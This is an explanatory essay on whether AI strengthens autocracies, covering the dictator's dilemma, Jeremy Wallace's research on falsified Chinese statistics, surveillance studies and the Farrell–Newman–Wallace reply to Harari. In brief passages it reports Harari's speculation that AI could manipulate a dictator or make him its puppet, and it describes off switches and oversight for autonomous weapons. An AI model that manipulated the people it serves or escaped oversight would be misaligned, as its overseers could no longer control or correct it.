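# Jeremy Wallace and the claim that AI favors tyranny

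## Why autocrats struggle to know their own countries

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that central control of information used to be a handicap, but that artificial intelligence (AI) removes it and so may tip the balance toward dictatorship. The "favors tyranny" thesis is the claim that AI gives autocracies an advantage, either over democracies or over their own citizens. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace answered in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can also feed autocrats' errors back to them and make them more dangerous. Wallace had already spent years studying how the Chinese government collects and distorts information about itself. He taught at Cornell University from 2015 to 2024 and, according to his website, is now the A. Doak Barnett Professor of China Studies at the Johns Hopkins School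 of Advanced International Studies, where his main project is a book on China's green technology.

Behind the dispute lies a problem much older than computers. A ruler whom people fear has trouble finding out what they think.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on dictatorship. He observed that rulers cannot use force or money to find out whether their subjects worship them sincerely or only on command. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did and often entered musical contests while in office, where he could learn very little from applause. Wintrobe (2001) later described the dilemma as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he has. More repression deepens this insecurity because people tell a ruler less when they fear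 him more.

Autocrats struggle to know their own countries partly because citizens hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people publicly express a preference they don't hold in private. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised everyone, including the revolutionaries. People who despised their governments kept quiet, so none of them knew how many others felt the same way. The governments looked invincible until enough people lost their fear, and then opposition could grow very quickly. In Romania, party officials assembled a rally to cheer Nicolae Ceaușescu, but the crowd jeered during his speech, and four days later he was dead. Kuran told the interviewer Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and are worse off for doing it, which helps explain why they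 stop so quickly once it looks safe.

Silence also hurts the ruler's opponents, because it hides discontent from the people who might organize it. Gehlbach and colleagues (2025) model this formally in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* In their model, under heavy repression, neither the autocrat nor the opposition knows how popular the autocrat is, and the ruler has only unattractive choices about whether to mobilize force. Such ignorance can keep a government in power for a long time, but it is a poor basis for running a country.

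The other source is the ruler's own officials. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when a person in charge (the principal) cannot easily get subordinates (the agents) to do, and report, what he wants. The worst case may be the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958 to 1962 to industrialize China quickly. Wallace (2014) recounts in *Juking the Stats* that local officials exaggerated their grain harvests to win praise. The central government believed them and took its usual percentage of the reported harvests, which left the farmers with nothing to eat. The famine killed about thirty million people.

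Democratic governments get much of their feedback from elections and a free press, which help them see whether their policies work and correct them. Autocrats have to find substitutes. They read petitions, commission secret opinion surveys, pay informers and collect statistics. Some tolerate small protests as a warning of discontent, though the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt showed how dangerous that can be. None of these methods fully solves the principal-agent problem. Wallace points out that monitors who answer to the local boss may know the facts but don't want to report them, while outside monitors are willing to report but struggle to get the facts.

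### Ruling by a few numbers

China's leaders after Mao relied on statistics more than most. In his book *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022), Wallace examines how a revolutionary Communist Party came to justify itself with figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. He also examines the harm this reliance on statistics did and why the party later began to stop justifying itself this way. The title plays on "seek truth from facts", a phrase of Mao's that his successor Deng Xiaoping used against Maoist utopianism.

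In Wallace's account, the party decentralized after Mao because the Cultural Revolution had exhausted people's patience with ideology and tight central planning had failed to produce growth. It let local governments experiment with markets and kept control of them by monitoring a few results. In *Is China losing GDP religion?* (2022), Wallace explains that numbers are attractive because they look objective and scientific and make it easy to compare provinces. They also offer something like accountability without elections, while leaders still decide what to measure. Deng was already talking about gross national product, a close relative of GDP, in 1979, fourteen years before China officially gave up the Soviet system of national accounts. Wallace calls this way of governing "limited quantified vision," meaning that leaders rule by a few numbers and ignore what those numbers leave out.

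The main instrument was an annual score sheet for local officials, or cadres. The party does not normally publish these, but Wallace and his research assistants found about 35 of them in yearbooks and document collections. He described how they worked in a December 2022 interview with The China Project, *How the Chinese Communist Party controls data*. Some targets carried a veto, so an official who failed to prevent unrest, or at times to hold down births under the one-child policy, lost the promotion however good the other results were. "Hard" targets covered growth, industrial output and tax revenue, while "soft" ones covered matters such as environmental protection. In his example, economic development earned up to 15 points out of 100, tax revenue 10, and the environment 3, so an official who had to choose between a factory and a clean river had reason to choose the factory.

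It succeeded in producing growth. China's economy grew sixteenfold between 1978 and 2008, and Wallace insists that the development was real, whatever officials did to the annual figures.

Wallace also makes the bolder claim that Beijing could have monitored local governments more closely but chose not to, because this gave local officials a free hand and let the center keep its distance from experiments that old-guard socialists would have attacked. In a 2023 review of his book, Patricia Thornton of the University of Oxford called this its most controversial point and could not see what evidence supported it. Thornton wrote that an equally plausible explanation is that the party-state of Deng's era lacked the capacity to monitor its agents and got better at it as the economy gave it more resources.

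Better sensors and software should keep leaders informed if they were ignorant because the state was poor at collecting information, but the technology may make no difference if leaders preferred not to know.

### Padding the figures

Local officials could inflate their own scores because they supervised the statisticians who produced them. Wallace made this point in a 2015 Good Authority article, *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*, after officials in China's northeast had confessed to inflating their numbers. In one case, Fortune (2015) reported, a county in Liaoning province had overstated its 2013 fiscal revenue by around 127 percent.

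Most padding was subtler than that and so hard to detect. Wallace took his method from an indiscreet remark by Li Keqiang, then party chief of Liaoning and later China's premier. According to a 2007 American diplomatic cable, Li called GDP figures "man-made" and said with a smile that he preferred to watch electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending.

Electricity use normally rises and falls with GDP, but electricity figures get little publicity and don't earn officials promotions. So for each province and each year from 2000 to 2009, Wallace subtracted the growth in electricity consumption from the reported growth in GDP. A widening gap could mean that the province had shifted toward work that needs less power, such as services, or that somebody had inflated the GDP figure. To distinguish between these explanations, he adjusted for industrial growth, income per person and the size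 of the service sector, and then checked whether the gap widened in years when the province changed its governor or party secretary. High reported growth helps officials' careers most in those years, and there is no obvious reason for real economic changes to follow the same schedule.

The gap widened by 0.9 to 1.0 percentage points across 299 observations from thirty provinces. This estimate is imprecise, and most versions of the annual analysis are statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Quarterly data showed larger effects, from about 1.2 to 1.6 points, with somewhat stronger statistical support. An extra 1.5 points could move a middling province from 10 percent growth to 11.5 percent, placing it among the top performers.

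None of this directly shows an official falsifying data. Departing leaders might have pumped real money into the economy, which would also raise growth at those times. Wallace checked for this in services and construction, where such spending should show up, and the effect remained. He describes the results as "consistent with" falsification, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

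Wallace thinks the memory of the famine kept officials from exaggerating as much as they had under Mao. Everyone would recognize 300 percent growth as a lie, so the aim was to report slightly more growth than the neighbors. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, used a statistical model to estimate a plausible growth rate and treated any excess in the official figure as falsification. Officials with informal ties to their superiors falsified less, presumably because they already had a decent chance of promotion and less reason to take the risk.

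A target can do some good even if it encourages cheating. Provincial leaders were supposed to keep industrial accidents within an annual limit. Many provinces reported totals just below the limit and almost none reported totals just above it, which strongly suggests that some falsified their figures. But Wallace also found that accidents actually fell after the government set the limit.

### What went uncounted

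Even honest figures would have missed a great deal. Smog, corruption and bad debt did not lower an official's growth score, and they piled up for years. Local governments hid trillions in obligations in off-the-books financing companies. By 2007 Premier Wen Jiabao was warning that growth had become unbalanced and unsustainable, but when the global financial crisis arrived the next year, his government flooded the economy with loans and stimulus money, which aggravated the most serious of these problems.

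The party did try to count more things. Kerry Ratigan, reviewing *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* in *Pacific Affairs* (2024), describes two attempts that Wallace compares. "Green GDP", which was supposed to subtract environmental damage from growth, was complicated and failed. PM2.5, a measure of fine particles in the air, succeeded. The US embassy in Beijing had begun publishing its own readings, which local officials did not control and anyone could check by looking outside. The readings increased public anger, the government adopted the measure, and the air improved.

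Xi Jinping took over the party in late 2012, when these problems were already plain. The following year the party secretary of Hebei province said in a public self-criticism before Xi that he had cared too much about the speed of development and too little about people's interests. Wallace calls what followed a "neopolitical turn": a long anticorruption campaign, more decisions at the center and in Xi's own hands, and a larger role for the party. He reads it partly as an attempt to fix existing problems, since corruption was slowing growth and the investigations gave Beijing much better information about the localities. It was also a hedge against slower growth, which would leave a government that justifies itself by growth in need of another justification.

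China's turn away from rule by numbers has been incomplete. Zero COVID was itself rule by a single number, and Wallace suspects that worry about the economy was a major reason the government abandoned it in December 2022. The policy also exposed a weakness in the new arrangement. Xi had attached his name to it for three years, so people who were sick of lockdowns could hardly blame low-level enforcers, and some protesters that November called for Xi to step down.

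### How machine learning works

When The China Project asked Wallace whether AI would bring official numbers closer to the truth, he said he had no easy answer. Computers can estimate crops from satellite images, which makes it harder to lie about a harvest, but technology has also helped the authorities clamp down on the press and on what individuals post. He did not know which effect was larger.

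The AI in question is machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To estimate crop harvests, for example, engineers gather thousands of satellite images of fields and pair each image with the recorded harvest for that field. These pairs are the training data. The program starts with more or less random settings, estimates a harvest for each image, and receives a score for how close it came. Engineers choose the formula for the score, called the objective function. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the settings to improve the score until the estimates are good. The program can then estimate harvests for fields that were not in the data. The language models behind chatbots begin the same way, by learning to predict the next word in text.

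The score measures how closely the program's predictions match the records, so errors in the records don't lower it. If county officials added 10 percent to every harvest they reported, a program with a perfect score will add 10 percent too. Engineers can also pick the wrong goal. If they score a program on predicting which counties will *report* a full harvest, it may do that very well and still be useless for predicting hunger.

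A program's predictions can also distort the data used to train its next version. Suppose the agriculture ministry sends inspectors only to counties where the program predicts a shortfall. The inspectors find some shortfalls there but none elsewhere, because they don't visit other counties. Engineers add these records to the training data, and the next version points to the same counties with more confidence. If someone in the capital wanted to know the answer, the ministry could break the loop by having somebody weigh the grain in a few counties picked at random.

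## The case that AI strengthens autocracies

The Atlantic published Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* in October 2018, in a series on whether democracy was dying. The title is more certain than the text, which is mostly about what AI "may" or "might" do. Harari closes by asking for rules on who owns data, which would make little sense if he thought tyranny had already won. The essay makes several separate arguments, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

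### Work, data and feelings

Harari first argues that twentieth-century economies needed ordinary people, who turned that need into political power. The Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutionaries were vital to the economy but had no say in politics. Machines used to compete with people mainly in manual skills, and now they also compete in cognitive ones. Harari knows of no third kind of skill in which people will always have an edge. He expects new jobs to appear, but most will require expertise, and by 2050 there might be a "useless class" that no employer wants. These people would struggle to win a revolt against an elite that doesn't need them.

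If this is right, citizens grow weaker everywhere, in democracies as well as dictatorships. It gives neither system an obvious advantage over the other.

Harari's argument about information does bear on that contest, and he calls it the most frightening part. He describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, concentration was inefficient because nobody at the center could process everything fast enough, which is one reason he gives for the Soviet economy falling so far behind the American one. AI can process it all, and may even turn the old handicap into an advantage, since machine learning improves with more data. A government that ignored privacy and kept complete records on a billion people would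 train better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. If it also ordered everyone to hand over their DNA and medical files, it would gain an immense lead in genetics.

On this account, the Soviets failed because they had too little processing power. Faster computers would have helped Mao less, because the harvest reports he received were false.

Harari describes a technology that might solve the problem of concealment, though he doesn't present it that way. He imagines North Korea making its citizens wear bracelets that track blood pressure and brain activity. Anyone whose readings showed anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a prison camp the next day. A ruler with such a device would no longer depend on what frightened people chose to tell him, and the dictator's dilemma would largely disappear.

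Harari's real example is less impressive. In October 2017 a Palestinian laborer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "Hurt them," and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they found the mistake. This was a false positive, meaning that the system flagged a harmless person as a threat. Harari uses the story to illustrate how closely governments will monitor people, but it also shows security forces acting on bad information from a machine.

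Harari's remaining argument is that someone who could manipulate emotions reliably, cheaply and on a large scale would have no need to abolish elections. People would go on voting, but bots that exploited their fears and hatreds would steer them on behalf of a human elite. In 2018 his only examples were hackers who had played on voters' prejudices in recent campaigns. Researchers have since run experiments on how well AI persuades people.

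All of this assumes that AI follows instructions. Harari writes that people should fear AI because "it will probably always obey its human masters," but that they worry instead that it will rebel.

### Second thoughts in *Nexus*

In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, Harari keeps the argument about centralization but no longer assumes that AI will obey. In an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he repeated that replacing Soviet party officials with AI might make centralized networks superior. Under Ceaușescu, the Romanian secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still could not keep track of everyone all the time. A future Ceaușescu could use phones, cameras and drones to watch people and AI to analyze what they record. Harari said Iran already uses facial recognition to identify women who drive without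 a hijab, and punishes them by, for example, confiscating their cars.

Harari adds that AI could endanger the dictator himself. Roman emperors and Soviet premiers always had to fear that subordinates would overthrow them or turn them into puppets, he told Spotmedia, though no democratic revolution ever toppled one. An autocrat who gives AI too much power runs the same risk from a system he doesn't understand. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, Harari also notes in the book that fear and punishment, the usual ways of controlling officials, don't work on bots.

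Harari thinks democracies are harder to capture in this way. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual."

No autocrat has yet lost power to an algorithm, so this is speculation. But a weaker version of the danger could arise even if the AI doesn't seek power. A ruler who sees his country only through a system that nobody around him can check depends on that system, as isolated monarchs depended on whoever controlled access to them.

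In *Nexus*, Harari also changes his argument about feelings. His main example is now Myanmar, where Facebook set its algorithms to keep people on the site longer, and they promoted hateful material because it did this well. Facebook estimated that 53 percent of the videos watched in the country started playing automatically. Harari argues that the hatred the algorithms spread contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya minority. In his 2018 essay he had imagined a human elite giving the orders, but no elite had told the algorithms to spread hatred in Myanmar.

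### Doing without enforcers

Rulers need people to carry out repression as well as information about whom to repress. Traditional repression takes large security forces, which are expensive and create a principal-agent problem more dangerous than padded statistics, since soldiers who can crush the opposition can also remove the ruler. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is an early scholarly account of digital authoritarianism, which is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor, manipulate or repress people. Feldstein argues that AI lets a small number of operators do much of the work of these forces, so the ruler spends less and has fewer armed men whose loyalty he must keep.

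Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is concerned less with cost than with the loss of human restraint. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that autocracies today must rely on people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how cruel they are willing to be. He argued that autocracies with sufficiently powerful AI would not face those limits. He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could defeat any foreign army and follow every citizen at home. Romania's army sided with the protesters in 1989, but a drone army would do so only if somebody had designed it to.

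Amodei describes a version of Harari's bracelet, an AI that reads all of a country's electronic communications. It might be able to list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so, and could detect and suppress disloyalty before it spread. He also repeats Harari's argument about work almost exactly. He writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that the democratic bargain may fail if that need goes away.

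Amodei's predictions are about AI much more capable than anything governments were using when he wrote, though he thought such AI might be only a year or two away. He also has a commercial interest. His first recommendation is to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors along with the Chinese government. But his argument about enforcers doesn't depend on that recommendation, and he also applies it to democracies. Democracies' safeguards against using the army against the public work partly because so many people would have to cooperate, and AI tools need very few people to operate them.

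Whether a machine would obey an unlawful order depends on how people build it. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to oversight by courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or engineers might train the systems to seek legitimate oversight. A democracy could adopt such rules, but a dictator would have little reason to unless he worried, as *Nexus* suggests he should, about his own drones.

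### What Chinese surveillance does now

China has gone further than any other country in using AI for surveillance. Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) that the country has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. He describes police in Chinese cities working like drone pilots, watching screens in command centers while software sorts the data. Officers can use language models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, for example, a person in a green hoodie. The software also recommends where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs.

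For about fifteen years the main task has been to join these systems together. Progress has been slow because cities and provinces bought from different companies, and police software often doesn't work with software used by other services in the same city. Two regions, which together hold a fifth of China's population, now share data across provincial borders. One covers Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, with about 109 million people, and the other covers Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million.

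Weber thinks this changes what the leadership can know. Local officials may slant their reports to win promotion, and those reports pass through several layers of bureaucrats. Cameras let leaders in Beijing watch events directly. This is the best reason to think AI might ease the problems that Wallace found in Chinese statistics. It applies to things a camera can record, such as a crowd or a fire, and much less to bad debts or private opinions. Beijing also can't yet watch the whole country this way, and news from Tibet still arrives through the bureaucracy.

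Much of the rest of Weber's article is about the future. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which AI agents carry out decisions as well as recommend them, and it chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the first pilot cities. Weber gives a hypothetical example of how such a system might respond to a protest. It could identify everyone who took part, bar them from public transport for two days, send messages warning their friends to avoid them, and assign them daily sessions with a chatbot that mixes interrogation and indoctrination. In the two pilot cities, people still set the goals and approve the important decisions.

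AI hasn't replaced human enforcers either. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that China's millions of informers and spies matter more than cameras or AI, and that the system could not function without them. Weber agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. He expects robots to take over some of this work, and in March 2025 police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin. For now, police robots can point out suspicious behavior but cannot arrest anyone, so Feldstein's savings and Amodei's obedient army are still mostly in the future.

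Even where the technology works, Weber doubts that it makes the party secure. In autumn 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometers overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, mainly for fun. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks, but they misjudged the ample information they had and were surprised by the rides' popularity. Police hurriedly shut the rides down after bicycles clogged the highway.

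Better surveillance also makes it harder for Chinese leaders to let people blame local officials for their troubles, as they have long done. Weber suggests that if citizens believe Beijing sees everything, they may ask why it does nothing about their complaints.

### Evidence from facial recognition

Weber describes what China has bought. It is harder to establish whether these purchases reduce unrest, because police tend to buy surveillance equipment in places that already have unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the main quantitative study, uses the weather to address this problem.

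The economists took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other public security agencies accounted for 28,023 of these. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

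Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases then rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather in the street and have no obvious connection to police budgets. An automatic procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This method gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

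The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This gives some support to Feldstein's claim about cost, at least for the police on patrol.

To test whether the AI worked, the economists looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets. It had less effect in prefectures (the level of government below the province) whose police already owned more AI. One additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect by a quarter, and by half when the police had also bought cameras. Cameras without AI made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference either, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect modern or well-run local governments.

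The reduction of a quarter applies only to the additional unrest that comes with favorable weather, not to all protests. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Police forces also choose whether to buy AI, so those that bought a lot may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities, including earlier unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local leaders, and none explained the result. Censorship could also have distorted the unrest data, which come from news reports. But the patterns were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, so censorship is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

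The second half of the study examines innovation, where Harari thought autocracies had been severely handicapped. Companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police work gives companies large amounts of data, which they can use to develop other products. This fits Harari's claim that a government with fewer scruples about privacy can get better algorithms.

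The contracts also tripled the chance that a company would start exporting, compared with contracts from other government agencies in places with similar unrest. But that chance was very low to begin with, and the economists found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies. They studied only facial recognition, so they could not tell whether the money and talent would have produced more in another field.

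Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. But they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI "(yet)", or that its AI innovation comes mainly from repression. Their unrest data end in 2020, before police had the language models that Weber describes.

The study measures unrest and innovation, but not how much China's leaders know about their country. Police who get better at preventing protests could even reduce that knowledge, since leaders may then have fewer warnings of discontent.

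## The reply by Wallace, Farrell and Newman

*Spirals of Delusion*, published in the September/October 2022 issue of the magazine Foreign Affairs, is about what leaders know about their own country. Harari had asked which kind of government could process more data, while Farrell and colleagues asked how a government finds out that it is wrong. They argued that AI may make this even harder for autocracies.

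Farrell had been considering the idea for some years. In his 2019 blog post *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, he questioned a view then common in Washington, that machine learning was making China's government frighteningly efficient because mass data collection and repression strengthened each other. Farrell suggested that their weaknesses might reinforce each other instead, though he called this no more than "a plausible conjecture." The post's title refers to *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott's 1998 book about governments that saw their countries only through bureaucratic categories and so missed the consequences of their actions.

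### Governments as feedback systems

The 2022 essay starts from a similarity between governments and learning algorithms. YouTube's software keeps updating its predictions about which videos will hold someone's attention. A government likewise adopts a policy, tries to find out whether it worked, and adjusts. Both go wrong when the feedback is bad.

Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the people who supply much of this information in a democracy have faults. Voters punish governments for things beyond their control, opposition parties exaggerate, and some journalists would rather entertain than inform. But they can all say that a policy has failed without going to prison. An autocrat who silences such critics loses their warnings. The essay's most recent example is Vladimir Putin, who seems to have invaded Ukraine after misjudging both Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army.

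The essay argues that machine learning may be a trap for such a ruler, who sees it as a way to learn what people think without the risks of elections or open debate. The ruler's ideology influences what officials use the software for, which objective engineers give it, and how everyone reads the results. If he believes that a minority is disloyal, he will want software that looks for disloyalty in that minority. It will find some, and he will take this as proof. Officials who share his belief will see nothing wrong, and the others have good reason to keep quiet.

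The results also look more scientific than an informer's report. The essay quotes the technologist Maciej Ceglowski, who called machine learning "money laundering for bias."

### Two districts

The essay's clearest example of such a loop comes from policing in democracies. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin has pointed out that software may send more police to neighborhoods with high arrest rates. The police then make more arrests there, which leads the software to send even more police. Farrell and colleagues expect something similar if an autocracy uses arrest records to identify possible dissidents.

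Suppose, for example, that a city has two districts, North and South, each with 5,000 people who quietly oppose the government. Last year the police arrested 120 of them in North and 80 in South, but only because the police chief distrusted northerners and posted more officers there. The city then buys software that assigns its 100 political police in proportion to past arrests, so 60 go to North and 40 to South. Both districts have plenty of opponents to find, and each officer arrests two a year, so the police again make 120 arrests in North and 80 in South.

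The software predicted that 60 percent of arrests would happen in North, and 60 percent did. Its score is perfect, but it is wrong about where the dissent is. More data would only make the mistake more convincing, because after ten years the records would show 1,200 arrests in North and 800 in South, a difference much too large to blame on chance.

The ratio stays at three to two because the software assigns officers in proportion to arrests. A more aggressive rule would make the error grow. If the software sent 80 officers to whichever district had more arrests, the next year's figures would be 160 and 40, and North would look four times as disloyal as South.

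The city could discover the mistake by posting 50 officers to each district for a year, since they would then make 100 arrests in each, but somebody has to suggest it. In a democracy, northerners could protest, sue or vote, with some chance of success, while in an autocracy a northerner who complained might be arrested.

Real police forces have other sources of information, which can weaken the loop. In a review article, *AI as Governance* (2025), Farrell notes that some criminologists think worries about predictive policing are overstated, though they accept that there are legitimate concerns about fairness and accuracy. The loop is probably harder to break when the police are looking for dissent. Burglary victims call the police whether or not officers are nearby, but quiet opposition to the government has no victim to report it.

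### Complaints, a virus and rural poverty

Censorship is the essay's Chinese case that most directly involves AI. Researchers speculated in a 2013 study that China was slow to remove online complaints because its leaders learned from them. By 2022 Beijing was putting more emphasis on social harmony and on protecting high officials, which made complaints harder to tolerate. Farrell and colleagues argue that if software finds and deletes complaints automatically, leaders will have more trouble noticing their mistakes, even those that damage the government. This is a prediction, and the essay gives no example of a policy that failed because software had deleted complaints about it.

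The failure to report the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan promptly had little to do with AI. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in late 2019, the Wuhan authorities didn't use the system. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a "SARS-like" infection, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over. Faster computers would have made little difference, because the Wuhan authorities didn't want Beijing to see the bad news.

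Xi Jinping had long called his campaign against rural poverty a signature victory powered by big data and AI. But some officials met their targets by moving rural people into city apartments, where they fell back into poverty. Despite the newer technology, the campaign still relied on limited quantified vision. Xi later acknowledged flaws in it and worried that "uniform quantitative targets" might be the wrong approach. The campaign supports the essay's claim that technology doesn't stop officials from gaming a number, but it also shows that bad news can still reach the top leader.

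Governments can also mislead themselves with their own propaganda. If a government floods social media with disinformation, its opponents find it harder to unite, but its officials also find it harder to tell what the public believes. Leaders may come to think a policy is popular when people hate it.

Wallace, Farrell and Newman expected language models to make this problem worse, and to cause trouble for democracies too. Contractors for American telecom companies had already sent regulators masses of fake public comments. These were easy to spot because they were nearly identical, but a language model could write 20,000 different ones.

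### The answer to Harari

In reply to Harari, Farrell and colleagues say there is no good evidence that machine learning makes mass mind control possible. Technology companies have spent enormous sums persuading people to buy one product instead of a nearly identical one, with less success than most people assume. Changing someone's political convictions is probably much harder. Research on YouTube suggested that its recommendations lead people to extreme videos mainly when they are already looking for them. Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that supposedly won the 2016 American election for Donald Trump with a secret technique, seems to have used ordinary personality surveys of limited value.

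These were good reasons for doubt in 2022. But applying evidence about shopping to politics requires an inference, and none of the evidence concerned software that can argue with a person.

Wallace, Farrell and Newman concede more about surveillance, which they say "could prove effective in the short term." So the finding by Beraja and colleagues that facial recognition helped Chinese police to limit unrest doesn't refute their argument. But the concession makes the argument harder to test, because they don't say how long the short term might last.

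### Why deluded dictators are dangerous

Farrell and colleagues think people in democracies would be making a serious mistake if they were glad to see autocrats misled by their own software. A government with false beliefs about its own people can do them terrible harm, as China's did in Mao's famine, and the essay warns that China's treatment of the Uyghurs could become far worse. Such a government can also misjudge other countries. If AI amplified nationalist biases, it could strengthen factions that want to conquer territory.

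Wallace, Farrell and Newman advise Western governments against making the blindness worse by corrupting an autocracy's administrative data or planting falsehoods on its social media. The falsehoods could leak back into democracies, and a misinformed ruler's decisions can hurt people far beyond his borders. The three recommend international rules on AI that would also spread knowledge of its political risks, including the risks to autocrats. They saw an opening because Chinese agencies disagreed about how to regulate AI. Some wanted to restrict private companies while leaving the government free to do as it liked, but others seemed to recognize that AI could be dangerous for the government too.

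One difficulty is that a leader must realize his information is bad before he will agree to do anything about it, and the essay itself argues that he may not. Beijing also has other priorities. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a policy that has moved between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China's leaders judge its technology and its economy. Protecting the government from misleading software has to compete with both goals.

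### How much of the argument is about AI

Farrell later wrote, in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), that the essay's "boldly stated arguments are better described as plausibility claims." He also said that he had written the essay out of irritation with Harari, but that he couldn't speak for his co-authors' motives.

That is a fair description of the essay. Wuhan and the invasion of Ukraine are good evidence that autocracies get poor feedback, but they don't show that AI makes it poorer. The essay supports that claim with cases from democracies, such as the arrest loop and an Amazon hiring program that learned to discriminate against women from recruiters' past decisions. It then argues that such errors would last longer in countries where nobody can safely object. In his 2023 post, Farrell welcomed a study of Chinese censorship by Eddie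 Yang, then a doctoral student, because it tested a similar argument with data.

A commenter on the post, who signed as LFC, had a different objection. LFC doubted that the Chinese Communist Party, which has been in power since 1949, needs especially good data on what people think. The unity of its elite and its close ties to the army may matter more. This is a strong objection to the essay's prediction that delusion will eventually lead to unrest and instability. But it doesn't lessen the worry about what a deluded government might do, since that government could stay in power and make more mistakes.

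One of the essay's technical claims is now out of date. In 2022 Wallace, Farrell and Newman wrote that success with one kind of AI doesn't easily carry over to another, so a company that excels at recommending videos to teenagers has no head start in building autonomous weapons. They thought progress often depended on engineers who could apply lessons from one application to the next.

General-purpose language models have changed this. Many earlier agents learned in a simulation of the setting they would work in and often performed badly anywhere else, according to a paper on AI agents from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In newer agents, a language model chooses the next step and which other software to use. In The Economist in November 2026, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi acknowledged that AI agents now solve major open problems in mathematics and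 hack into websites.

An autocrat can therefore apply AI to many more tasks than Wallace, Farrell and Newman expected. Most of their argument about feedback still holds, because it didn't depend on AI being narrow. Frightened people still hide their opinions, though a better model may be able to infer some of those opinions from behavior. The leader still decides what to ask and whether to believe the answer, and an official who thinks the answer is wrong still takes a risk by saying so.

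The weaker step is now the claim that the results will confirm what the leader already believes. A program trained only on arrest records has nothing to compare them with. A general-purpose model has learned from a vast amount of other text, so its output could show why arrests are a poor measure of dissent, or that a county's harvest report doesn't fit its rainfall. Whether it does depends on how its developers trained it and on whether anyone dares to ask.

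### Language models in the bureaucracy

In *AI as Social Technology*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) examine what happens when officials rely on such models. They compare AI with older inventions such as markets and bureaucracies. All of these reduce a complicated world to something simple enough to act on, such as a price or a census category, and lose information in the process. Developers train AI models to do well on average, so the models tend to do worse in rare or new situations, and their output may not show it. This is a serious weakness for a ruler who wants warning of a revolt unlike any before it.

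The paper applies Wallace's work on padded statistics to a new case, in which senior Chinese officials might use language models to assess their subordinates. Farrell and Shalizi accept that this could give the center more control. But an official whose career depends on the assessment can order his staff to write documents that make him look good, and the model will draw on those documents. Whether superiors or subordinates gain the advantage will depend on the details of the technology and on how people respond to it.

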